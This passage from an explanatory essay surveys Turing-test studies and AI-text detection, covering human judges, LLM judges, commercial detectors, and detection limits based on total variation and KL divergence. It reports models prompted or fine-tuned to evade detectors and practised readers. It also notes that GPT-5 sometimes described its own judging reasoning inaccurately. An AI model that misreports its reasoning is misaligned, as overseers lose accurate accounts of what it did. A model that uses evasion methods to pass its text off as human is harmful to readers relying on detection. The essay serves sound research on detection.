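Before the three-party experiments, Jones and Bergen worked on a simpler test in which each judge talked to one partner for five minutes and said whether it was human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time and ELIZA 22 per cent of the time. The title is misleading, because the judges recognised real people as human 67 per cent of the time. If half their partners had been people and half GPT-4, they would have been right 56.5 per cent of the time, which is poor but better than chance. When students judged GPT-4o with the same instructions, they took it for a human 77 per cent of the time and recognised real people as human 71 per cent of the time.

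GPT-4o's win rate in the three-party test was only 21 per cent. The model had no persona there, and interrogators could compare it directly with a person, so either change could have caused the drop.

Temtsin and colleagues are suspicious of the persona in the earlier experiment, a young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes and did not take the game very seriously. They say it closely resembles Eugene Goostman, the imaginary 13-year-old. GPT-4-Turbo may have lost their own stricter test partly because they asked it to use both formal language and frequent grammatical errors, an odd combination. According to Jones and Bergen, interrogators in the three-party tests of older models had identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

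Researchers have also tried the test in groups. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes discussions among 17 people and 19 language models in which every participant was both a player and a judge. Participants sometimes mistook the models for people.

### Practised judges

Turing said in 1952 that the jury should not be expert about machines, so Temtsin and colleagues kept computer scientists and philosophers out of their games against GPT-4-Turbo. Excluding experts makes sense if the aim is to learn what ordinary people will believe, but someone who wants to infer a machine's abilities from a pass needs judges who are as hard to fool as possible.

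Knowing a subject doesn't seem to be enough to reliably tell machine output from human work. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) covers several studies in which professionals judged work from their own field. University lecturers recognised 57 per cent of machine-written academic texts and 64 per cent of human ones. Experienced reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery had difficulty telling real research abstracts from imitations, and professional running coaches often could not tell whether a person had written a half-marathon training plan.

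Practice with machine writing makes a much larger difference. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of fewer than 1,000 words. Half the articles came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and a language model wrote a counterpart to each with the same title and subtitle.

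Four of the readers did not use language models, or did not use them for writing. They flagged 57 per cent of the machine articles as machine-written, but also about 52 per cent of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Even so, they rated their certainty at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The other five often used language models to write or edit. They flagged 93 per cent of the machine articles and only about 3 per cent of the human ones.

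The researchers had found the first of these skilled readers in a small initial group and then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. All four did well without training or feedback, which suggests that their experience was the reason.

The five skilled readers then judged four more batches of articles, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-Pro and some by GPT-4o that a model had paraphrased to avoid detection. For the last batch, the researchers paid the readers for lists of the clues they used, turned the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-Pro to write articles that would fool someone who followed it. The readers' majority verdict was still right on all 60 articles in that batch. Across the study, it was wrong on one article out of 300.

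A majority vote improves on the accuracy of good judges but adds little when each judge is barely better than chance. If five judges make independent mistakes and each is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority will be right 99 per cent of the time. If each is right only 52 per cent of the time, the majority will be right 54 per cent of the time. In Russell and colleagues' study, the readers' mistakes were less likely to coincide because they looked for different things. One noticed that people in the machine-written text were often named Emily or Sarah, while others concentrated on quotations, grammar or the habit of listing examples in threes.

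The skilled readers were not always reliable individually. One caught 93 per cent of the paraphrased articles but only 17 per cent of those by o1-Pro, and none of those written to evade detection. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, as the Finnish judges had. Another, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on words that AI overuses, wrongly labelled 30 per cent of the human articles in the Claude batch as AI-written. Experience with one model may therefore not prepare a reader well to judge text from another.

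These results seem to conflict with those of Jones and Bergen, who found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently made interrogators more accurate. This may be partly because Jones and Bergen asked about chatbot use in general, whereas Russell and colleagues selected people who used models for writing. Russell and colleagues' judges also read articles of several hundred words, which have room for stock phrases, invented quotations and a vaguely optimistic ending, while Jones and Bergen's interrogators saw only a handful of messages of up to 300 characters each. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology, rewarding correct verdicts, and letting people practise with feedback to find out whether practised judges would do better in conversation.

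Judges can also draw on knowledge of the person or group that the machine is imitating. In Wellyanto and colleagues' Individual Turing Test, systems tried to imitate a volunteer whose private messages covered ten years. The systems did far better with strangers than with the volunteer's acquaintances, who were not fooled. Segersven and Henttonen report a similar result from a test among rock climbers. The model could reproduce the facts and slang of climbing but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training, which someone who has never climbed might not think to raise.

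## Using classifiers and AI models as judges

When people can't identify machine-written text, researchers can check whether they missed some evidence by showing the same texts to a better judge. Zhao and colleagues tried this with two language models and a simple classifier.

### The same answers, different judges

The short stories in their experiment came from the Strange Stories test, which psychologists use to measure how well people understand what others think and intend. GPT-4 and GPT-5 responded to the stories without being told to sound human. The researchers kept only answers that earned full marks, and paired 119 from GPT-4 and 120 from GPT-5 with correct human answers to the same stories.

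The 3,824 human judges each read one pair. Half had to find the machine's answer and half the human's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 then each judged the pairs that contained their own answers, as many times as people had.

Zhao and colleagues scored the judges with d′ ("d-prime"), a statistic that separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of choosing whichever comes first. Suppose the judge has to find the machine's answer. The hit rate H is how often the judge says "first" when the machine's answer does come first. The false-alarm rate F is how often the judge says "first" when it comes second. Then

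d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Judges who can't tell the answers apart say "first" equally often in both cases and score 0. Judges who tend to pick the wrong answer score below 0.

| Judge | Machine answers by | d′ when finding the machine | d′ when finding the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
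| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

These scores have a ceiling. The researchers calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers, from only four judgments in each order, and then averaged the results. Four correct judgments out of four would make d′ infinite, so they used a standard correction that turns four out of four into 4.5/5 = 0.9 and none out of four into 0.5/5 = 0.1. A judge who made no mistakes would score 1.28 + 1.28 ≈ 2.56, and GPT-5 reached about four fifths of that. Because of the correction, the usual formula for converting d′ to a percentage of correct answers would be misleading here.

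People could still tell GPT-5's answers from human ones, but only barely when asked to pick out the human. A researcher who used fewer people and only that task might well have reported that GPT-5 passed. When GPT-5 judged the same answers, it identified their source with few mistakes.

People also did better when asked to pick out the machine's answer from a pair than when asked to pick out the human's, even though finding either one identifies the other.

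GPT-4 scored negatively because it tended to choose the longer answer, whether it was asked to find the human's or the machine's. The longer answer was usually its own, so this worked only when it was looking for the machine's. It also tended to choose the first answer. If Zhao and colleagues had tested only GPT-4, they would have concluded that language models are worse judges than people.

### Encoding and readout

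Zhao and colleagues use "encoding" for the amount of information a text holds about its source, and "readout" for a judge's use of that information. To measure encoding, they trained their classifier on 12 features of the answers, such as length and repetition, to predict which of the two answers in a pair was the human's. It was right for 98.3 per cent of the pairs with GPT-4's answers and 92.5 per cent of those with GPT-5's.

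The second figure probably underestimates the available evidence, since a classifier with more features might find more. So GPT-5's answers were somewhat closer to human ones than GPT-4's, but most of the evidence for telling them from human answers was still there, and people had become much worse at using it.

To find out why, the researchers trained more classifiers on the same features, this time to predict the judges' choices, and compared the weights in the two kinds of classifier. The resulting measure, alignment, is 1 if a judge relies on the features that distinguish the sources and interprets them correctly, and −1 if the judge interprets them all in reverse. Across the two tasks, people's alignment was 0.78 and 0.70 when judging GPT-4's answers, but only 0.62 and 0.35 when judging GPT-5's. As a judge, GPT-5 scored 0.92 on both tasks.

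People still treated length as a sign of AI writing. It had been the best clue for identifying GPT-4, but GPT-5's answers were no longer reliably longer than human ones. Dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors were now the useful clues, but many judges gave them little weight. When the task was to find the machine, frequent chatbot users did use these newer clues, and they were also more accurate.

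The classifier had an advantage over the people because it learned from labelled answers to the same eight stories, while each person made one judgment without practice. The human answers in the two experiments also came from different participants, so the smaller difference may not be entirely due to GPT-5. GPT-5 judged only its own writing, which may be easier for it to recognise than another model's.

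We also can't infer much about competence from the result. Every answer was correct, and the classifier relied on typing errors and commas, which give no reason to think that GPT-5 understood the stories less well than people did. Passing is more informative when the judge is stronger, but a stronger judge also detects more differences that don't matter.

GPT-5 sometimes explained its own judgments inaccurately. Its explanations usually mentioned features it had used, but sometimes got the direction wrong. For example, it reported treating greater detail as a sign of AI, when it tended to attribute more detailed texts to people. People described their own reasoning more accurately. Checking a model's verdicts against texts of known origin is therefore a better way to assess it as a judge than considering whether its explanations sound sensible.

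### Classifiers trained on the imitator

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested models that were meant to pass as human, unlike the machine in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. They used nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, imitating a particular user or, on Bluesky, a cluster of similar accounts.

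The researchers trained a new classifier for each imitating model on equal numbers of human and machine replies, then tested it on replies it had not seen. Each classifier was based on BERT, a language model designed to analyse text. When the imitating models had only a description of the user, the classifiers were always at least 85 per cent accurate.

The researchers then tried to make the replies harder to detect. Giving the models ten of the user's earlier replies reduced the classifiers' accuracy by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10. Further training on human replies (fine-tuning) made some models harder to detect and others easier. Finally, each model wrote 20 versions of every reply, and a different classifier picked the one that looked most human. After all these changes, the BERT classifiers still identified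 70 to 80 per cent of replies correctly, although each reply was only a sentence long.

Base models, trained only to predict the next token of existing text, were harder to detect than instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow instructions. Pagan and colleagues suggest that the extra training adds regularities of style. This counts against using indistinguishability as a measure of usefulness, because the extra training also makes a model convenient to work with. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was no harder to detect than one with 8 billion.

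The replies that looked most human were also less like what the user had really written. The researchers measured closeness of meaning with cosine similarity, which compares numerical summaries of two texts and is 1 when the summaries point in the same direction. From each set of 20 versions, they chose the reply closest in meaning to the real one and, separately, the reply most likely to fool a classifier:

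| Platform | Median similarity, closest in meaning | Median similarity, most human-looking |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| X | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Reddit | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The two methods picked the same reply only 5 to 10 per cent of the time, and chance alone would produce 5 per cent.

Pagan and colleagues conclude that human style and fidelity of meaning are competing goals for current models. In an earlier stage of the study, the settings that made replies harder to detect also lowered their median similarity to the real replies on all three platforms. The table is weaker evidence and doesn't prove this alone, since choosing replies by their similarity to the real one is bound to raise similarity. A person can also answer the same post in many ways, so a reply that differs from the real one isn't necessarily a bad imitation.

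The study tested nine open-weight models, most of them small, so its claim that even the most advanced systems remain easy to detect is too broad. It shows that a classifier given many examples of a model's output can find differences from human writing in very short texts, including differences in emotional tone that remained after the models had learned to use hashtags and emojis as people do.

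### Detectors in 2026

Most people who want to check a text can't train a classifier on its author. They use a general detector, such as Pangram, GPTZero or Originality.ai, which has to work on text from any writer or model. A detector can flag human writing as machine-made (a false positive) or miss machine writing (a false negative).

Epoch AI tested the versions of these three products that were available in June 2026. The human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before ChatGPT's release. Three leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote 297 passages in response to basic requests such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". They wrote another 297 after reading five passages by one of the human writers, with instructions to copy the style.

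| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged as AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, basic request | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| AI passages missed, copied style | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| The same, scientific writing only | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Even with 0 false positives out of 495, the actual rate could still be about 0.6 per cent, which could mean many false accusations at a large university. Imitation is the larger problem. With only five sample passages and an instruction, a quarter of the scientific texts got past each detector, and Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations of scientists.

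Other evaluations also found that the best commercial detectors do well on plain AI text of reasonable length. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) used 1,992 passages from six genres and found that commercial products beat open-source ones throughout. Pangram made almost no errors on medium-length and long passages. All three commercial products were less accurate on passages of fewer than 50 words, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. A detector would therefore probably perform poorly on any single message from Jones and Bergen's games.

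By the end of 2026, ordinary language models had become as good at this as the specialised products. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one text at a time and asked who had written it, without examples or web access. Across 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 per cent of the texts that AI had written entirely, the same share as Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, while Pangram flagged none. (One of the co-authors works for Pangram's maker, but Epoch AI's test of an earlier version also found no false positives.)

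On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, released in 2024, was 55 per cent accurate at deciding who had written the prose, little better than chance. GPT-5.2 reached 75 per cent in 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94 per cent in 2026. Accuracy closely tracked the models' general ability. This fits the contrast between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, so a researcher who used an AI judge in 2024 and found no difference should repeat the test.

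AI judges can often identify the company or person behind a text, as well as whether it is human or machine. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best judge of human texts, Claude Fable 5.2, identified who wrote 55 per cent of 15,136 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. It did best with people whose names it rated as familiar. Similarly, in Wellyanto and colleagues' test, a volunteer's friends were harder to fool than strangers.

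All these error rates depend on each text having a single source. When a person writes a text and a model polishes it, detectors classify the result differently. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of human-written abstracts that AI had lightly edited, while GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 per cent. But in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram was the more lenient detector, labelling 74.7 per cent of polished peer reviews as human, compared with 10.5 per cent for GPTZero.

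Even for purely human writing, a detector's error rate depends on which verdicts count as labeling the text AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives when only a firm "AI" verdict counted. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident verdicts also counted.

### New models and new styles

A detector can become less accurate without changing. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained classifiers on different selections of the rewrites and set each one to flag 1 per cent of human abstracts.

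Classifiers trained on the version they were judging typically caught 99.9 per cent of its rewrites. Those trained only on the same company's earlier versions usually did well too, but they caught only 26.6 per cent of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8 per cent of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. These two versions differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary.

A classifier trained only on GPT-4 flagged at most 0.6 per cent of the rewrites by GPT-5 and later OpenAI models, a lower rate than the 1 per cent of human abstracts it flagged. Classifiers trained on OpenAI's newest models, in turn, caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites. The models' style had changed, and each classifier detected only the style it was trained on, so the low detection rate does not show that GPT-5 had learned to write like a scientist.

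An obvious remedy is to use many classifiers and flag a text if any of them objects. With 23 classifiers that each flag 1 per cent of human abstracts, independent errors would add up to

1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 0.21

or about one human abstract in five. The errors partly overlapped, and the real figure was 11.9 per cent. A single classifier that had trained on a mixture of all 23 versions kept false positives below 1 per cent but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram made the same trade more sharply. It flagged one human abstract out of 5,000, but it missed 6.5 per cent of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8 per cent of Muse-Glimmer's. The company has since replaced that version.

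Fine-tuning can change a model's style just as abruptly. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, at a median cost of $81 per author.

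The same 28 writers, along with 516 college-educated general readers, then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Participants chose the better-written excerpt or, given a passage by the real author, the one closer to that author's style, rather than trying to identify the AI excerpt. The percentages below for ordinary models are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

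| | Ordinary models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers chose AI for quality | 27% | 58% |
| Expert readers chose AI for style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers chose AI for quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers chose AI for style | 51% | 80% |
| Pangram flagged the AI excerpt | 97% | 3% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preferences, and Pangram almost never identified the fine-tuned models' excerpts as AI-written. The two changes seem connected. Among the ordinary models' excerpts, experts disliked the ones that Pangram scored as most machine-like, partly because these contained more clichés. After fine-tuning removed many of the clichés, the experts' dislike mostly disappeared.

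Yet the fine-tuned excerpts could be distinguished from the human ones. Experts preferred the machine's excerpt for style 74 per cent of the time, and a preference that strong shows that the texts differed, as GPT-4.5's win rate did in Jones and Bergen's games. Pangram did not detect the difference, but it had neither the original passage nor the rival excerpt for comparison.

Fine-tuning did much less to hide a model in Pagan and colleagues' study than in Chakrabarty and colleagues'. The two studies used very different kinds of text, but they also used different judges. Pagan and colleagues trained new classifiers on the fine-tuned models' replies, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues used detectors that had presumably not been trained on their models' output. A classifier trained on the fine-tuned excerpts might have caught many of them, as Nakajima and Mizuno's did after training on Muse-Glimmer.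 Until someone tests this, Pangram's 3 per cent is better evidence that the detector missed differences in style than that the model matched the authors' style.

### Four possible outcomes

Giving the same texts to people and to machine judges can produce four combinations of results. A test with only one kind of judge can only narrow these to two. For example, readers in Loth and colleagues' study couldn't spot machine-written news, a result that could fit either of the last two rows below.

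| People | Machine judges | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Can tell | Can tell | The texts differ in ways that people notice. The machine fails the test, though it may still be competent. |
| Can tell | Cannot tell | The texts differ, and the machine judges missed the evidence. They may need training on this model's output. |
| Cannot tell | Can tell | These people would accept the machine's work as human, but the texts still differ. Whether that matters for competence depends on the difference: wrong facts would matter, and unusual punctuation probably would not. |
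| Cannot tell | Cannot tell | None of these judges found a difference. A better one might, and only a calculation that covers every possible judge could rule that out. |

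## Calculating what the best possible judge could detect

Nobody can build the ideal judge, but we can calculate how well it would score if the sources differed by a given amount, and no real judge can score higher than that.

### A single text

Let H(x) be the probability that the human source writes text x, and M(x) the probability that the machine does. A coin toss decides which source the judge sees. The ideal judge names whichever source was more likely to write the text, so its chance of being right is

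½ × Σ max(H(x), M(x))

where Σ adds up the values for every possible text. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the gap between them. Since H and M each add up to 1, the formula becomes

best accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV, where TV = ½ × Σ |H(x) − M(x)|

TV is the total variation distance. It is 0 if the sources have identical distributions and 1 if no text could come from both.

Suppose people answer "How are you?" with "fine" 50 per cent of the time, "good thanks" 40 per cent and "I'm doing well!" 10 per cent, while a machine gives these answers 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the time. The gaps are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The total variation distance (TV) is half their sum, 0.3, so the best possible accuracy is 65 per cent. A judge can reach it by answering "machine" only after "I'm doing well!".

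Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a judge can avoid all mistakes only if the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources is exactly 1, meaning that no text could come from both. Ordinary prose is unlikely to meet that condition, although the judge's error rate may still be tiny.

The formula also gives a minimum value for TV from a real judge's score. No real judge can beat the ideal one, so TV must be at least twice the judge's accuracy minus 1. If a classifier is right 85 per cent of the time, TV is at least 0.70, provided that the classifier judged enough new texts to rule out luck. A person who is right 55 per cent of the time establishes a minimum of only 0.10, but TV could still be 0.70 or higher, because the person may have missed most of the evidence. In *TURING* (2026), two automated detectors scored 88 per cent, clearly better than people did on the same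 texts. If half the texts were human, TV was at least 0.76.

### One text from each source

In many tests the judge compares a human text with a machine text. A limit that Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* applies to these tests. It limits a detector's AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random machine text a higher suspicion score than a random human text. AUROC is also the accuracy of a judge who sees one of each and picks the one with the higher score as the machine's.

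To derive the limit, consider the set of texts that a detector flags. Its hit rate is the sum of M(x) over that set, and its false-alarm rate is the sum of H(x). The difference is largest when the detector flags exactly those texts that the machine is more likely to write, and it then equals TV. So the hit rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV, and it can't exceed 1. Averaging this ceiling over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1 gives

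AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − ½ × TV²

If TV is 0.1, the best possible judge is right 55 per cent of the time when shown a single text, and at most 59.5 per cent of the time when shown one from each source. The same limit gives a minimum TV for a known accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' classifier correctly judged 92.5 per cent of the pairs that included an answer by GPT-5, so TV was at least about 0.61 for those answers.

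The upper limit on the hit rate matters most to anyone who wants to avoid false accusations. A detector that catches 90 per cent of machine texts and flags only 1 per cent of human ones is possible only if the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to become harder as language models came closer to human writing, and their estimates of TV were lower for larger versions of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. To make the calculation manageable, however, they sorted all tokens into five groups and recorded only each token's group. Because grouping can hide differences but not create them, the true distances may have been much larger. In 2026, the detectors that Epoch AI tested separated plain AI text of about 500 words from human writing almost perfectly, which is possible only if TV for such text was still close to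 1.

### Better questions and more text

A judge who asks questions can increase TV by choosing them well. Schnell gives each questioning strategy its own TV, so the best possible accuracy depends on the largest TV that any strategy can produce. Suppose no human would give the telltale answer that the machine gives to one question in a hundred. After ten random questions, TV is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10, and even the ideal judge is right only 55 per cent of the time. Asking only the revealing question gives a TV of 1.

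More text also helps the judge. Suppose people end half their messages with a full stop, and a machine ends 60 per cent of its messages with one. For a single message, TV is 0.1, so the ideal judge is right 55 per cent of the time. In 100 messages, people use about 50 full stops and the machine about 60, and each count typically varies by about 5. The ideal judge is then right about 84 per cent of the time, and with 400 messages about 98 per cent.

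The gap between the expected counts grows in proportion to the number of messages, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. If the machine used full stops in 51 per cent of its messages instead of 60 per cent, TV would be a tenth as large and the judge would need 100 times as many messages to do equally well.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) concludes that detection is nearly always possible with enough samples. If TV is above zero for one sample, it approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. The paper states that the best judge needs a number of samples proportional to 1/TV². That many will always be enough, but a judge may need far fewer. For example, the machine that gives one impossible answer in a hundred has a TV of 0.01 per random question, and a judge has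 a 95 per cent chance of catching it with about 300 questions.

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that these results assume the judge knows both distributions and has many independent samples. A teacher may have only one essay, by a student whose usual writing they don't know. A longer text also helps less reliably than more samples. Schnell notes that extra text can never make the best judge less accurate, but it need not bring the error down to zero. For example, if a machine differs from people only in how it opens a letter, the rest of the letter doesn't help the judge tell them apart.

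### Reading until the judge is sure

Barnett and Besiroglu ask how much text a judge needs to reach a chosen level of confidence. They use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald described in the 1940s.

The judge starts with a total of 0, which represents even odds. After each token, the judge adds

ln(H(token) / M(token))

where both probabilities take the earlier text into account. Positive values favour the human and negative values the machine. By Bayes' rule, the total is always the natural logarithm of the current odds. A judge who wants confidence γ therefore stops when the total reaches ln(γ / (1 − γ)) in either direction. For 90 per cent confidence the odds must be 9 to 1, and ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

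Suppose a message begins "honestly mate dunno", and each word is one token. People are twice as likely as the machine to start with "honestly", three times as likely to continue with "mate" and one and a half times as likely to add "dunno". The odds that a person wrote the message are then 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9 to 1, and the judge can stop after three words. The judge needs only these ratios, not how common each word is. Most tokens provide much less evidence, and some favor the wrong answer, so the odds usually rise and fall before they reach a limit.

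The average evidence per token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For human text it is

D = average of ln(H(token) / M(token))

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is zero if the sources are identical and positive otherwise, so the total tends to drift towards the correct limit.

To find the expected length of the test, write B for ln(γ / (1 − γ)). A judge who stops at confidence γ is right with probability γ. The total therefore ends near +B with probability γ and near −B with probability 1 − γ, if we ignore the small amount by which the last token overshoots. Its average final value is γB − (1 − γ)B, or (2γ − 1)B. Wald proved that this average also equals the expected number of tokens multiplied by D, so

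expected tokens ≈ (2γ − 1) × ln(γ / (1 − γ)) / D

For 90 per cent confidence, the numerator is 0.8 × 2.20 ≈ 1.76. For 99 per cent it is about 4.50, so reaching 99 per cent takes about two and a half times as much text. Halving D doubles the amount of text needed at any confidence level.

### Estimating the evidence from a model's training loss

Developers train a base model on human text and score it by the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. This score, the cross-entropy loss, is the average of −ln M(token), and it has two parts:

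average of −ln M = average of −ln H + average of ln(H / M)

loss = entropy + KL divergence

The entropy is how unpredictable human text would be even to someone who knew the exact probabilities. The KL divergence is the extra loss from the model's errors. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next in human writing, but a model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its loss is 0.916 nats, made up of 0.693 nats of entropy and 0.223 of KL divergence.

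Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020) used this split in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* to argue that a lower loss makes a model's text harder to detect. If the best possible judge keeps its false alarm rate fixed, the share of machine texts it misses falls roughly as e^(−nD), where n is the number of tokens in the text and D is the KL divergence per token. A model with half the KL divergence can therefore write about twice as much before the judge is equally likely to catch it.

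In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to measure how the loss falls with scale. Their formula, the Chinchilla scaling law, consists of a floor of 1.69 nats per token, which no amount of training removes, and a reducible part that shrinks as models and datasets grow. If the floor is the entropy of human text, the reducible part is the KL divergence. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, gives it as

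D = 1070 / C^0.154

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, divided as well as possible between a larger model and more data.

Liu assumes that GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That makes D about 0.14 nats, so an ideal judge would need 1.76 / 0.14 ≈ 13 tokens, or about eleven words, to be 90 per cent confident. With only one token, the judge's accuracy would be at most about 63 per cent, because Pinsker's inequality limits TV to √(D/2), here about 0.26.

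### How much slower real judges are

Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the average amount of output a given judge needs to see to reliably distinguish the model from a human expert. For language, output is measured in tokens, but any unit can be used. If a chess program has a k-performance of 250 moves against a grandmaster, the grandmaster needs to see 250 moves on average to tell that it isn't human. Most games are shorter than that, so the program would usually get through a single game undetected.

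Human judges miss some of the evidence and give some of it too little weight. Barnett and Besiroglu represent both problems with one number, the slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a real judge needs than the ideal judge. With Liu's version of the scaling law and 90 per cent confidence, the expected lengths are:

| Training operations | KL divergence per token | Ideal judge | Judge with slowdown 10 |
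|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²³ | 0.28 nats | 6 tokens | 60 tokens |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.14 nats | 13 tokens | 130 tokens |
| 2 × 10²⁷ | 0.07 nats | 26 tokens | 260 tokens |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 0.03 nats | 53 tokens | 530 tokens |

Each row uses 100 times as many operations as the one before, but the length only doubles, because 100^0.154 ≈ 2. (Liu's figure for GPT-4 and a slowdown of 10 is 170 tokens instead of 130, because the essay uses odds of 10 to 1 and leaves out the factor 2γ − 1.)

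Overlooking evidence and underweighting it can have very different effects, though Barnett and Besiroglu treat them as nearly the same. On a text of fixed length, a judge who takes in only one token in ten will make more mistakes than the ideal judge. If a judge instead takes in every token but gives each a tenth of its proper weight, the total is a tenth of the ideal judge's and has the same sign. When forced to choose, this judge is therefore exactly as accurate as the ideal one, but less confident. The table describes a judge who overlooks tokens.

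To measure the factor, Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment in which volunteers press a key to reveal a text one word at a time, and stop when they are 90 per cent sure whether a person or a model wrote it. The researchers would reward speed and calibration, meaning that the verdicts should be right about 90 per cent of the time. After the volunteers had plenty of practice, the researchers could compare the average number of words they read before stopping with the number the ideal judge needs. Repeating the experiment with different kinds of text would show whether the factor is constant.

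The ideal judge's reading length is hard to calculate because it depends on the probabilities of human text, which nobody knows. Liu suggests replacing the human source with a second language model, so that researchers can calculate both sets of probabilities exactly. That would give a reliable slowdown factor for telling two models apart, but people may be better or worse at telling a model from a person.

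Nobody seems to have published such an experiment as of December 2026. Epoch's forecasting model uses a median slowdown of 53, which came from an internal poll.

### An estimate from Human or Not?

Liu also made a rough estimate from an online game that Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) describe in *Human or Not?*. More than 1.5 million people played it in the first month. Each chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot, in messages of up to 100 characters, and then guessed which it was. The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4, and had made-up personalities, local news to talk about and delays that imitated typing.

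Players were right in 68 per cent of games, recognising 60 per cent of the bots and 73 per cent of the people. They called 60 per cent of bots and 27 per cent of people "bot", so TV was at least 0.33 for these short chats. The overall score slightly overstates players' skill. Roughly 60 per cent of partners must have been human for the three percentages to be consistent, so always guessing "human" would have been right about that often.

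Liu assumed that a player saw 30 to 50 tokens from the other side and was right 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Those accuracies correspond to odds of 1.5 to 1 and 2.3 to 1, or 0.41 and 0.85 nats. The player therefore gained about 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token, while an ideal judge would gain 0.14, so Liu put the slowdown factor between 5 and 14.

This estimate is probably too low. It treats all the evidence as favouring the right answer, but players guessed wrong in 30 to 40 per cent of games, so the average evidence for the truth must have been smaller. Including the missing factor of 2γ − 1 raises the range to about 12 to 86. That formula still applies only to judges who stop when they are sure, whereas these chats ended after two minutes. For a test of fixed length with many small pieces of evidence, the range is about 8 to 55.

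All three ranges rely on a KL divergence calculated for GPT-4 as a base model, although the game used several models and told them to play characters. The ranges also assume that the slowdown factor doesn't vary by topic. Players recognised the bot in 68 per cent of chats about geopolitical conflicts, but in only 54.7 per cent of chats where someone commented on spelling.

A slowdown factor also implies that judges eventually get the right answer. But judges who take the evidence to point to the wrong answer, as Jones and Bergen's interrogators did with GPT-4.5, might become more confident in that answer as they read on, which no positive slowdown factor can describe.

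### The unknown entropy of human text

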